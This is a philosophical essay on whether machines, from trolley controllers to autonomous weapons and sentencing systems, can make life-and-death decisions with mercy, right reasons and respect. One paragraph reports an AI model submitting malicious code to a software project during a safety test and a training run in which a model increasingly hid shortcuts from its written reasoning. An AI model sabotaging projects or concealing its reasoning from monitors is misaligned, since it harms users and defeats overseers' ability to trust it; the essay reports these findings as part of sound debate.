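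The machine lacks what the philosopher Linda Eggert calls moral receptiveness. A receptive person perceives moral features as moral ones, so the woman at the switch sees a man with a claim not to be killed, where a detector might register only an object on the rails. She can also reason about how such features bear on one another, even in situations unlike any she has met. She cares about getting the decision right and is troubled that she might get it wrong. Eggert thinks some decisions ought to be difficult. Even when turning the trolley is right, it sacrifices a man's life, and someone who found the choice easy would not have grasped that.

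A machine may come to have something like the first two components, perception and reasoning, but testing what a system writes can hardly show that it has the third. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models lack moral competence if it includes motivation and concern for others. A machine that did care might itself have moral standing, as Jenkins and Purves (2016) point out in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, and we would then have to ask whether we may create it to do our bidding.

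It still isn't obvious that caring improves a decision that was correct anyway. Suppose two doctors each rightly switch off a dying patient's ventilator. One knows that she is ending a life, and the other is thinking about lunch. Most of us would think worse of the second doctor, but her inattention doesn't make her patient's death any worse. This suggests that the value of receptiveness is mainly agent-centred. Eggert suspects that receptiveness matters for criminal sentences but not for sorting recycling, and leaves open where else it matters. It can also harm the person who decides. The woman at the junction may have nightmares for years about a choice she got right.

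In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) attributes the problem to the nature of ethics, which he thinks is personal in a way that science is not. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. With aggressive treatment, the father would probably live another ten years in poorer health. Without it, he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam follows the advice of an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would recommend, and he sleeps soundly. Sparrow finds this shallow. It would not be shallow to let an app calculate mortgage payments or to trust a mechanic about a noisy engine, because anyone competent could solve those problems for Adam. But the decision about his father is Adam's own, and if it turns out badly, the remorse will be his too, whatever the app advised.

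Sparrow adds that moral advice gets some of its weight from the adviser's life. The same sentence can be profound when someone who has faced the choice says it, and banal when it is printed on a tea towel. A machine has no such life, and it lacks the face and voice by which we tell sincere remorse from a show of it. So he thinks no machine will be capable of ethics for the foreseeable future.

The case of Adam is convincing, but that may be because he is a son. A son who leaves his father's fate to an app fails in a duty to his father. The woman at the switch has no such duty to the man on the track, and a member of a kidney committee is supposed to decide as any fair-minded colleague would. So when a decision concerns strangers, it seems to be a virtue that anyone could have made it in the same way. The point about faces also seems too strong. People take moral advice from letters and from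 books by authors they have never seen, although Sparrow could reply that they assume the writer has lived a human life.

### Declining to kill

If we hold the verdict fixed, we overlook that understanding can lead someone away from the verdict everyone expected. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer collected stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not want to fire. Robert Graves, sniping in the First World War, saw a German soldier taking a bath behind the lines and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell held his fire when an enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell wrote that a man in that state was visibly a fellow creature. As Walzer understood the rules of war, they allowed shooting either man, because a soldier remains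 a legitimate target even when he is bathing or half dressed.

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, bases an argument on this kind of freedom. A person ordered to kill can refuse, even at the last moment, but an autonomous weapon will attack the target it has selected, and nobody can revise the decision to kill once the weapon is on its way. According to Kokhanovskyy, the drones in the 2024 test in Ukraine sent back no video, so no one could have reconsidered attacking a particular soldier.

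Leveringhaus accepts that enemy soldiers have no right to be spared, but he thinks that rights are only part of morality. In his view, killing someone can be undesirable even when it is permissible, and pity and mercy are reasons not to fire. He also considers the objection that his argument comes too late, since modern weapons have already separated soldiers from the people they kill. NATO pilots over Kosovo, for example, released their bombs from 15,000 feet and never saw their targets. Leveringhaus answers that a pilot still has to decide to release the bomb, though he grants that his argument makes many established weapons look worse than people assume. He does not think the argument justifies an absolute ban on autonomous weapons. Because killing enemy soldiers does not violate their rights, saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of human agency.

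This is a reasonable position, but the freedom to refuse is less attractive when we consider all its uses. A soldier who may spare an enemy out of pity may also spare one because he looks like his brother and shoot another who doesn't. Some soldiers use their discretion to be cruel. Even the man Orwell spared was partly lucky, because Orwell might have shot him if he hadn't been holding up his trousers. Perhaps he would have had no complaint if Orwell had shot him, if nobody owes anyone mercy, but it is hard to admire the practice as a whole when survival depends on looking pitiable.

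Mercy to one person can also lead to another's death. Mercy isn't possible at the junction, since sparing the one man kills the five. A committee member who bends the criteria for a patient with an affecting story denies the kidney to someone whose story she hasn't heard. The harm in war is less certain, but the man in the bath may pick up his rifle the next morning. Leveringhaus's argument is strongest where sparing a person does little harm to others, which is fairly common in war and in sentencing and rare on the road.

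A soldier's refusal to shoot does not always save the target. Graves avoided killing the bather himself by handing his rifle to the sergeant beside him, who shot the man. Being human did not make the sergeant merciful. In another of Walzer's stories, an Italian officer, Emilio Lussu, could not bring himself to shoot an Austrian who was lighting a cigarette. He asked his corporal to do it, but the corporal also refused, and the Austrian lived.

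Designers could also instruct a machine to spare anyone who is bathing or has no weapon within reach. Since it has no life of its own to protect, it could wait longer than a frightened soldier before attacking. A system that had learned from enough stories might even spare a man holding up his trousers, though nobody would think to put him on the list. It is doubtful whether this would be mercy, because mercy normally means sparing someone out of concern for him. But the man would still be alive, and a soldier would presumably rather face the enemy more likely to spare him, whatever the reason.

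The ability to refuse has a further value when many people share it. A ruler who wants troops to fire on a crowd needs most of them to obey, and some may not. With autonomous weapons, the ruler needs only the few people who control the machines. Engineers might build in a refusal to carry out unlawful orders, but whoever controls the software could remove it. This is a strong reason to be wary of replacing armies with machines. But it concerns orders that ought to be refused, so it does not show that anything is missing when a machine carries out a justified killing.

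### The officer who doubted the warning

The best-known refusal of this kind came on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the satellite warning system showed that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Procedure required him to report an attack to his superiors, but he reported a false alarm. He thought a first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he distrusted the new system. He later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. Sunlight on high clouds had set off the alarm.

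Petrov's case, often cited to show why a human being must stay in charge, differs from Orwell's. Orwell knew that he was looking at an enemy and chose to spare him, whereas Petrov had to work out whether there were any missiles. He was right and the machine was wrong, so his case is evidence about error, and a better program could have used the same clues. Because he was unsure, he also had to make a moral judgement, comparing the risk that a false report would lead to nuclear war with the risk that dismissing a real attack would delay the response to incoming missiles. A designer who anticipated that comparison could build it into a system too.

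A designer could not easily have supplied Petrov's readiness to set the procedure aside in a situation that its writers had not foreseen. That readiness is close to the judgement McDowell described, and it is a good reason to keep someone like Petrov in the bunker for as long as machines lack it. But one success does not show how often such judgement is right, and an officer who dismissed a genuine warning would also have been relying on his instincts. Petrov also could not have launched anything himself. If he had passed the warning on, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to believe it.

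## Acting for the right reasons

It is doubtful whether a machine shows mercy when it spares a bathing soldier because he fits a description on its list. In their second argument, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser extend this doubt from sparing people to killing them. They suppose that a machine always makes the right choice, setting aside their claim that nobody could write morality out as a code. They still object that the machine does not make that choice for the reasons that make it right.

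If it is right to turn the trolley at the junction, it is right because five people will otherwise die, and the woman turns it for that reason. We can also say that the controller moved the rails because five people were ahead, but perhaps only in the way we say that a pipe burst because the water in it froze. The freezing explains why the pipe burst, but it was not a reason the pipe acted on.

In steps, the argument runs:

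1. Whoever decides that a person will die ought to decide it for the right reasons.
2. A machine does not act for reasons at all.
3. So a machine that decides that a person will die does not decide it for the right reasons.
4. So there is always a moral reason against letting a machine make such decisions, even if it makes them correctly.

The first premise comes from the just war tradition, a body of thought about when and how to fight, which owes much to Augustine. In this tradition, a state needs both a just cause and the right intention before it goes to war. Purves and colleagues extend the requirement of right intention to soldiers on the battlefield, and they can cite Augustine and Thomas Aquinas in support. They argue that soldiers' private motives matter even though soldiers act for the state, just as we care about a police officer's intentions even when she is only carrying out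 her official duties.

### Two soldiers who obey the rules

The first of their two main examples is a racist soldier who fights in his country's just war of self-defence because he hates the enemy. He kills many of them, but only lawful targets, and he never uses more force than the rules of war allow. Most people find something bad in this. The likely explanation is that the soldier "is acting for the wrong reasons" (quoted in Madock, 2024, *Robot warfare*). The case is evidence that we expect more of soldiers than obedience to the rules.

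A machine does not hate anyone, so Purves and colleagues need a second case, the sociopathic soldier, which Dombrovszki (2021) reproduces in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. This soldier gets no pleasure from hurting people, but he doesn't treat the fact that an act would harm someone as a reason against it. When a neighbouring state invades his country, he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers without recognising that their suffering is bad. He too obeys the rules, and he lacks a good motive without having a bad one. Madock's summary has him killing indiscriminately, which would spoil the example because we could then object to his choice of victims and ignore his motives. Purves and colleagues argue that anyone troubled by sending him to war should be just as troubled by sending a machine.

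They compare this unease with a complaint by the philosopher Bernard Williams against utilitarianism, the view that we should always do whatever produces the most good. Williams imagined Jim, a traveller who can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them himself. Williams thought the utilitarian answer, to shoot, was probably right, but he objected that utilitarians treated it as obvious, as the sociopath would.

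An army can't always screen out sociopaths, and we put up with the few who get in. Purves and colleagues reply that foreseeing this is different from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of sociopaths to fight, which deploying autonomous weapons would resemble. They also consider whether sociopathic soldiers might have an advantage, since people who feel nothing will not suffer for the choices they make in battle. They take this to show only that a society should choose its soldiers carefully, not that it should prefer soldiers without moral feelings.

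The sociopath is a less clear example than he seems. Part of what disturbs us is surely what he might do when his orders change or nobody is watching. Purves and colleagues stipulate that he obeys the rules, but this is hard to believe, just as it is hard to believe that a machine never errs. He also lacks the concern we think people should have for one another, whereas a lifebelt isn't callous for floating past a drowning man. It is unclear how much of our unease would apply to a machine once the danger and this human failing are set aside.

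### Right actions and worthy actions

The philosopher Julia Markovits holds that an action has moral worth when someone performs it for the reasons that make it right. Purves and colleagues say their objection to autonomous weapons fits this account, because they think such a weapon can do the right thing but can never perform a morally worthy action. They borrow an example from Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum, in which a man gives Mary flowers either to cheer her up or to make her boyfriend jealous. The flowers are the same either way, but the gift is generous only if he gives them to cheer her up.

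This is the clearest form of the argument, and it makes a gap easier to see. Somebody who hands in a lost wallet because a policeman is watching earns no credit, but he has done what he ought to do. Moral worth seems to be about how well an act reflects on the person who does it, so it isn't obvious why someone who decides matters of life and death must act worthily, as the first premise requires, and not just rightly.

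When the racist soldier is the only person who can stop an attack on a village, it seems that he should shoot and that he should be ashamed of why he wanted to. The philosopher Michael Slote says that an act is right only if its motive is good. On that view, the soldier acts wrongly every time he fires, even to save the village. He can't get rid of his hatred in the next ten seconds, so he would apparently have to let the villagers die.

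If motives don't settle whether an act is right, the loss of moral worth may still be a loss, but not one we usually count against a machine. A fence round a pond means that no passer-by will ever dive in to rescue a child, and we don't consider the lost chance for heroism a drawback of the fence. Purves and colleagues could answer that killing differs from rescuing because a killing needs a justification, which somebody should understand when it takes place. I think this is the strongest argument for the first premise, though it appeals as much to what the person killed was owed as to what is admirable in the killer.

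### Whether machines act for reasons

Philosophers disagree about what acting for a reason involves. Donald Davidson held that it takes a desire and a belief. The woman at the switch wants fewer people to die and believes that turning the trolley will achieve this. On another account, she has to take the five lives as counting in favour of turning it. T. M. Scanlon understands this as something like a belief that one thing is a reason for another. Mark Schroeder understands it as a kind of salience, so that she finds herself thinking about the five when she thinks about the switch. Purves and colleagues hold that a machine can do none of this. In a later paper with Skerker and colleagues, two of them added that beliefs and desires probably require consciousness, which they expected to be decades away in machines if it was possible at all.

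Unlike the weapons that Purves and colleagues had in mind, current language models can explain a decision at length and will often change it when someone changes the facts. But a model's explanations are poor evidence of why it made a decision. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered a model's written reasoning. The share of the model's shortcuts that its reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

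Some researchers think psychopaths cannot appreciate moral reasons, while others think they recognise moral facts but are not moved by them. Purves and colleagues assumed the first view for their example, but the model's behaviour in the first finding looks more like what the second view describes. Neither finding shows that models have no reasons. A person who hides her motive still has one, and a model may still be responding to something it leaves out of its written reasoning.

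There is a respectable case that machines act for reasons. Madock grants in a note that, strictly speaking, autonomous weapons will have reasons for their decisions, although these will be hard to determine and unlike human ones. One might say that an agent acts for a reason if it would have acted differently without that reason. The controller meets this condition, since it would not have switched the rails if the five had been on the side track. A thermostat also meets it, which suggests that the condition is too weak. A better one would require the agent to respond to many kinds of consideration, including criticism. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* contends that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so useful ones would have to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. A robot that could do this would have much of what we look for in a person who acts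 for reasons, whether or not it was conscious.

The second premise therefore depends on whether acting for reasons requires consciousness, and nobody has settled that. Rejecting the premise would help defenders of autonomous weapons, but they could no longer say that the machines are free of bad motives, since a machine that can act for good reasons can presumably act for bad ones.

### Soldiers as they are

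The best-known reply is based on autonomous weapons' freedom from bad motives. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, points out that real soldiers do not always act as they should. He argues that it is better to send a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. If only reasons mattered, only ideal soldiers would be preferable to the weapon, and the weapon might be preferable even to them once we count the human lives that sending it could save.

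Young's conclusion depends on how much bad motives matter compared with good ones. Suppose that killing for the right reason adds one unit of value, killing for a wrong reason takes away b units, and killing for no reason, as the machine does, counts as zero. If a soldier acts for the right reason with probability p, and otherwise for a wrong one, he does better than the machine only when p > (1 − p)b. If good and bad motives matter equally, so that b is 1, he must act for the right reason more than half the time. If bad motives matter nine times as much, he must do so more than 90 percent of the time. So a soldier who is merely likely to act well does worse than the machine only if bad motives matter a good deal more than good ones. This is plausible enough, since killing a man out of hatred is dreadful and killing him for the right reason is perhaps no more than we expect.

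How often soldiers act from bad motives is partly a factual question. Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, cites a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General on soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the marines thought that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Four percent of the soldiers and 7 percent of the marines admitted to having harmed non-combatants unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically. The legal scholar Heller (2023) complains that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a nonexistent ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and is immune to negative emotions.

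These figures are alarming, but they measure how troops thought about and treated civilians, not why the same troops fired at enemy fighters. A marine with contempt for the local population may still shoot a gunman to protect the man next to him. It is also unclear whether that is the right reason. If soldiers must be thinking of the justice of the war, few have ever met the requirement. If loyalty to a comrade is enough, most probably meet it most of the time, and Young's comparison looks better for the soldiers.

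Skerker and colleagues concede that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, they say, a concern about motives would lead us to welcome the machines. Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that did not depend on how well the weapons worked, but whether their objection favours human soldiers depends on the motives those soldiers actually have.

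### Landmines and driverless cars

An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it. Suppose engineers fit one with sensors so that it explodes under enemy soldiers but not under children. Purves and colleagues accept that their argument implies a serious objection to the new mine that does not apply to the old one, because only the new mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They add that the new mine would still be morally better in another respect, since ordinary mines are notorious for killing civilians, and that one has to weigh the objection against this benefit.

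The concession keeps their view consistent, but its implication is hard to accept. If one soldier dies stepping on an old mine and another dies stepping on a new one, it is hard to believe that the second death is worse in any respect because the new mine would have spared a child. The problem seems to come from the first premise, which applies only to decisions. An indiscriminate weapon doesn't select its targets, so it can't select them for the wrong reasons or for no reason, and the objection doesn't apply to it.

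The objection could be repaired by limiting it to cases where a machine takes over a decision that a person would otherwise have made. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) defends a similar idea in reply to Heller, who thinks that talk of weapons "deciding" treats them as if they were human. The commentary argues that replacing a human decider with a machine matters even if the machine does not decide the way a human does. With this limit, neither mine is worse than the other, since neither replaces a person who would have looked at the man before killing him. The objection still applies to a drone sent in place of a rifleman.

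Driverless cars raise the opposite difficulty, because the argument seems to count against them too, and many people want them. A car that must hit one pedestrian or another does not act for the right reasons any more than a weapon does. Purves and colleagues respond that people build driverless cars for peaceful purposes, and that the cars will rarely make lethal decisions, whereas autonomous weapons will make them all the time.

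Dombrovszki rejects both. A country fighting a just war may also deploy weapons for a good purpose, to protect innocent people and end the war sooner. He thinks that only accidental deaths of non-combatants should count towards frequency, because enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, and on that measure weapons and cars differ only slightly. His point about purpose is fair. His point about frequency is weaker, because the example of the racist soldier is supposed to show that his reasons matter even though he kills only legitimate targets. But frequency could at most increase the total loss, and it cannot explain why a single death caused by a car should involve no such loss.

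A better distinction would be based on the person the machine replaces. A driver who swerves in a panic is hardly acting for moral reasons, so little is lost when software steers instead. A soldier who watches a man through a rifle sight for several minutes has time to consider why he should shoot. A slow decision about a ventilator would also be closer to the soldier's case than to the driver's, even though ventilators aren't designed to kill. Purves and colleagues are not very worried if their argument applies to cars. They want any AI system to meet a "high bar" before it makes life-and-death decisions, and they think it plausible that none could.

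### The reasons of whoever deploys the machine

A bullet doesn't need to act for the right reasons as long as the person who fires it does, and perhaps the same is true of an autonomous weapon and the commander who sends it. Dombrovszki argues that the military chain of command makes commanders responsible, and that it is plausibly enough for them to give their orders with the right intention. He adds that armies want machines without a moral sense because such machines follow directions precisely, so their developers intend the likeness to a sociopath.

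The case of the racist soldier suggests that a commander's good intentions aren't always enough. Even if his commander sent him to defend the country for good reasons, we still object to his killing out of hatred. But the soldier has a motive of his own, and Purves and colleagues hold that the machine has none, so it is hard to see how a machine could undermine the commander's reasons in the same way. It can, however, act in situations that those reasons did not cover.

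*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* presents this as a dilemma: an autonomous weapon is either a human institution in physical form or a genuine agent. If it is an institution, we should treat its actions like other things that many people bring about together. If it is a genuine agent, it can bear responsibility, and it may have rights and interests too. According to the paper, Purves and colleagues want a machine that makes real decisions but is incapable of bearing responsibility for them. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow likewise accepts that the strongest form of his objection depends on seeing the robot, and not the people who order it into action, as doing the killing.

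The dilemma is a stronger objection to the claim that the machine itself decides badly than to the claim that a person is missing from the decision. Suppose a commander sends a drone into a valley to stop an armoured column, and it kills a soldier who has left the column to fetch water. She had a good reason for sending the drone, but she did not have him in mind, and whether her reason extends to him depends on facts she never considered, such as whether he was still part of the attack. If killing him was right, there was a right reason to do it, but nobody acted on that reason.

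The junction is different because the installer's reasons seem enough there, or nearly enough. The installer wanted fewer people to die and set the controller to turn the trolley when that would save more people than it killed. The woman acts for the same reason, and it applies to the man on the side track as much as to anyone else. All she adds is recognising that the reason applies today.

Young considers the related possibility that a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commanders' reasons for deploying it. He concludes that this would not be a good reason to prefer soldiers, whether regular or ideal. But it does suggest that we should examine the commanders' motives. Weapons that feel no hatred can still carry out a hateful order, so an army of them could carry out a racist order without any racist soldiers in the field.

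### A reason and not a ban

Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, judges the argument unsound. He takes it to conclude that deploying these weapons is impermissible even if they come to make moral decisions as well as people do. Madock also treats it as an argument for impermissibility, and tries to show that it has an absurd implication. He imagines a war in which all the soldiers stay at home and machines fight one another in an area without civilians, under rules that both sides accept. Such a war must be permissible, he argues, because nobody dies. But the argument implies that it is impermissible, because the machines fighting it cannot act for the right reasons.

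Madock's example does not refute the argument as Purves and colleagues intend it, because their requirement concerns decisions about who lives and who dies, and no machine makes such a decision in his war. They also claim only that there is a strong pro tanto reason against letting autonomous weapons make life-and-death decisions, not an absolute prohibition. Other considerations could outweigh that reason, for example if the weapons made significantly fewer moral or practical mistakes than soldiers. If nothing outweighs it, deploying the weapons could be wrong all things considered. Simpson's charge is more serious if one of the premises is false, because even this weaker conclusion would then lose its support.

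The first premise is the more doubtful one. It is plausible that a person who kills should understand why the killing is justified, but much less plausible that every device that distinguishes between targets should. The premise could be limited to machines that replace someone who could have considered the individual case. It would then avoid the problem with landmines and most of the problem with cars, and would support a modest objection to some uses of autonomous weapons. That objection is even weaker when the soldier being replaced would have fired out of hatred.

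## Respect for the person whose life is at stake

An objection based on the reasons and motives of whoever does the killing leaves out the person who dies. The man on the side track may not care why the woman turned the trolley. On another objection, he has a claim to a decision by someone who understands what his death means, and an automated controller does not give him this even when it moves the rails correctly. If so, delegating the decision wrongs him, and the moral loss goes beyond a virtue the decider lacks.

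### Dignity and recognition respect

People usually make this objection in terms of dignity, a word with several meanings. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, distinguishes the dignity that every human being has and nobody can lose from kinds that come in degrees, such as the dignity of high rank or of someone who behaves honourably in terrible circumstances, as Nelson Mandela did. Confusing these kinds makes it seem contradictory to say both that concentration camp guards robbed prisoners of their dignity and that nobody can take a prisoner's dignity away. One solution is that the guards degraded the prisoners by treating them as if they lacked a worth that they still had. Arguments about AI are mostly about this worth, which everyone has equally.

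In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall used the term "recognition respect" for giving proper weight, in deciding what to do, to the fact that someone is a person. He contrasted it with esteem for someone's merits. A judge may rightly think a defendant cruel and dishonest, but she still has to let him speak.

On this definition, a decider shows respect in deciding. A detector that registers an object on the rails shows no respect, but it doesn't insult the man either, any more than a falling branch insults the person it hits. If a delegated killing is disrespectful, the disrespect must come from a person who should have considered the man's life and arranged not to. Anyone who argues from respect therefore has to identify that person.

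### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka has an answer, because she writes about doctors and judges, who already have duties to the people they decide about. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a dignity that entitles them to recognition respect.
2. When a decision will end or transform someone's life, respect requires somebody to bear its moral weight. This means endorsing the judgement for this particular person, aware of what it will mean for them.
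3. An AI system cannot bear moral weight.
4. A doctor or judge who only reports the system's output does not bear it either.
5. So delegating the decision denies the person recognition respect, even if human experts would have reached the same verdict.

Susienka grants that AI systems are agents in a thin sense, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But she thinks they lack self-consciousness and do not share our vulnerability, which helps make compassion possible. Even if a future system could bear moral weight, she doubts that we should give it a duty that comes from a relationship it is not part of, such as a doctor's duty of care to her own patients.

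Susienka thinks a defendant needs the judge to see him as an equal while he is at the judge's mercy. One might object that a system that treated everybody alike would be treating them as equals, but she replies that treating people alike is not enough to recognize them.

A lottery is a hard case for the second premise. Suppose two patients need the last ventilator equally badly and the hospital draws lots. Lots can't grasp anything, and nobody endorses the judgement that this patient in particular should go without. Yet many people would call this the most respectful method, because it treats neither life as worth less. Susienka could answer that the staff recognised both patients when they chose to draw lots, but a hospital could say the same of an AI system that it adopted after careful thought. A better answer is that a lottery involves no judgement about either patient, whereas an AI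 system ranks patients by their features, and the one who loses learns that something about him counted against him. It is more plausible that a judgement like that should come from somebody who endorses it.

A judge who stands behind her judgement is inwardly troubled by what she is doing. Outwardly, she listens to the defendant, explains the sentence to his face and puts her name to it. It is easier to see the outward part as something the defendant has a claim to. If a judge heard him for a week and answered all his questions but felt nothing, his complaint would be rather weak. Some firing squads have given one member a blank cartridge so that each can hope he did not fire a fatal shot. This deliberately spreads the moral weight, but the condemned man hardly seems to have a complaint about it, though he would have one if the judges who sentenced him had arranged not to know which of them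 had decided.

### Judged as a statistic

Susienka also objects that AI systems draw conclusions about a person from data about large numbers of other people, so a court might sentence a defendant partly because of his postcode or what his parents did. "I deserve a judgment about my case", she writes. She quotes a similar complaint by Nassim JafariNaimi about the trolley problem, which describes the man on the footbridge only as heavy. JafariNaimi suggests replacing him with "my fat teenage brother" to show how inhuman the description is.

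This complaint is partly right, but Susienka goes too far when she says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. A doctor who warns a patient that surgery would probably kill him is relying on what happened to earlier patients, and she would be reckless to ignore it. A judge's sense of who will reoffend also comes from past cases, but the defendants she remembers are a smaller and less reliable sample than statistical records. So the problem must be that some facts should not count, rather than the use of statistics itself. It would be unfair for either a judge or a machine to hold a defendant's parents' crimes against him, because those crimes are not facts about him in the way that a patient's scans are facts about the patient.

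A more specific worry is that a system cannot take account of whatever is unusual about someone. This is a fair criticism of a risk score based on a few dozen entries on a form, but less fair to a language model, which can read a defendant's whole letter and consider a detail that no form covers. The more of his case a system considers, the weaker his complaint that it treated him as a data point, though still no person would have read his letter.

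### What the people who delegate lose

Susienka argues separately that people who hand their decisions over damage their own dignity by giving up responsibility for themselves and their society. She follows the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that democracy requires every mature person to take part in forming the values that people live by. Dewey feared that people who felt shut out would lose their sense of "effective responsibility". Susienka also draws on Norman Spaulding, who argues that in a free society every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who has to pronounce a harsh sentence on the woman in front of her may begin to doubt the law. If software applied the law instead, nobody would be in a position to have that doubt when it mattered.

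This seems plausible for courts, because a society often learns from individual cases what its laws do to people. But the loss falls on judges and the public, and the defendant has no complaint of her own about it unless the judge's doubts would have helped her. Susienka thinks the damage occurs even in a single case but is more serious when delegation becomes a general practice. Such damage is hard to see when software takes over from a driver who would have had one second to react.

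Susienka argues for a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases and wants public debate to settle which ones. She accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and mentions cases where the alternative was delayed policies and legal decisions. When it is, she thinks we should admit what we are giving up and try to limit the damage.

### A relation with the enemy

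Sparrow argues that respect requires a relationship even in war, where soldiers may never see the enemies they kill, unlike Susienka's judge, who meets the defendant in a courtroom. He starts from *War and Massacre* (1972), in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel holds that when we intentionally do something to another person, we must aim at him as a subject. Our action should express an attitude to him, not just to the situation, and he should be able to recognise this. Killing can meet that condition if it responds to the threat he himself poses. A soldier who asks whether the figure in her sights is a civilian is asking whether that person has a right not to be shot by her. Sparrow says that when an autonomous weapon selects the target, in a sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

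Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a similar case from human rights law. Sharkey reports that he thought an autonomous weapon reduces its target to an object to be destroyed, with no chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes his view that using unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement is an "affront to human dignity". The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that due process includes a right to question the rules and to appeal to human understanding. This is a strong point about courts and policing, but on the battlefield a soldier who has not surrendered gets no hearing from his enemies anyway.

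Skerker and colleagues think Sparrow may have missed the point of Nagel's argument. In their reading, Nagel cares about why the victim becomes a target. Attacking a man because he chose to fight respects him, whereas attacking him for his ethnic group or for being in a certain area does not. A sophisticated weapon could make that distinction. Nagel's words give some support to both sides, because he asks for a reason that concerns the victim, which a machine could apply, but also for an attitude towards the victim, which a machine presumably doesn't have.

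### What soldiers owe one another

Skerker and colleagues still think that killing by machine disrespects soldiers, and they base this view on an agreement between enemies. Everyone normally has a claim-right not to be killed, which means that others have a duty not to kill them. In their account, soldiers waive this right for enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and in return gain permission to attack them. Hardly any soldier has expressly agreed to this, but they argue that we can attribute the agreement to people who join an army, because states need protection and no authority above them can declare which side is just.

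Skerker and colleagues then hold that a soldier could give up such a right only to someone who can have duties, because permission to kill calls for judgement about when not to use it. That judgement requires appreciating what a life is worth, which they think we learn from our own lives, by caring about our projects, failing at some of them and knowing that we will die. A machine has no such life, and they consider it worse placed than a sociopath, who at least values his own existence.

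An officer also cannot pass her permission on to an autonomous weapon. A client who lets an accountant see her finances has not agreed to his sending them to another firm, and an executive cannot leave his negotiations to his seven-year-old daughter. So an officer who sends an autonomous weapon breaks the agreement and wrongs the soldiers it kills, however carefully it selects them. Skerker and two colleagues say that a wounded soldier could reasonably resent this officer, although he could not reasonably resent an enemy who shot him in the ordinary way. They aim to explain an aversion to autonomous weapons that many people feel, though one of the three does not find death by robot worse than death at the hands of a terrorist.

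The account has one clear advantage over the argument about motives in the previous section, because it requires only that soldiers can understand what they are doing. A soldier who fires in a rage therefore doesn't break the agreement. But the account has odd results. Skerker and colleagues accept that an army of trained dogs, of children or of sadistic sociopaths would wrong its enemies. Suppose two men in a trench die from lawful shots, one fired by an ordinary soldier and the other by a sadistic sociopath in the same platoon. If the second man had given up his right only to people who can value life, he suffered a wrong that the first man did not, though perhaps nobody will ever know which man suffered it.

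It is also unclear why soldiers would refuse to extend the agreement to machines. Both sides are supposed to benefit from it, and a soldier might well benefit if the enemy's weapons recognised surrender more reliably than frightened young soldiers do. Skerker and colleagues say that waiving a right in favour of a machine is a category mistake, as it would be with a toaster. But the soldier could give the enemy officer the right to use the machine. Skerker and colleagues would answer that the machine, not the officer, does the targeting. Whether that answer succeeds depends on how different autonomous weapons are from the long-range weapons armies already use.

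### Artillery, missiles and mines

A gunner who shells a map reference never sees the men there. An officer who launches a cruise missile at distant coordinates is unlikely to know whom she will kill. Someone who lays a mine cannot know even in principle, because it is not yet settled who will step on it. Sparrow raises the missile and the mine as objections to his own argument. He concedes that if their users can have the right relation to their victims, it is hard to see why a commander who launches an autonomous weapon cannot.

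If respect requires somebody to consider the victim as an individual, then most artillery fire is disrespectful, and so was much of the killing on the Western Front. If respect only requires recognising that the lives of the people at the other end matter, a commander can do that before she launches a drone. Sparrow notes that comparing the new weapons with familiar ones may make people more uneasy about the familiar ones instead of less uneasy about the new ones. That response would be consistent, but it would mean that the moral loss is not unique to AI.

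Skerker and colleagues reply that a missile officer on a submarine chooses the target himself and can grapple with what he is doing, knowing that his own side is vulnerable to attack too. This is a real difference, but many existing weapons fall somewhere in between. In Jacobin's interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow describes the Israeli Harpy, which flies around until someone switches on an air defence radar and then crashes into it. An American anti-ship missile picks the most valuable ship in a group, or the next most valuable if another missile has already destroyed the first. Some anti-tank mines can tell an armoured vehicle from a tractor, and can let several pass so that the whole column is in the minefield before one explodes. Sparrow finds it hard to get very worried about such mines and easier to see a problem with something like Anthropic's Claude choosing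 targets.

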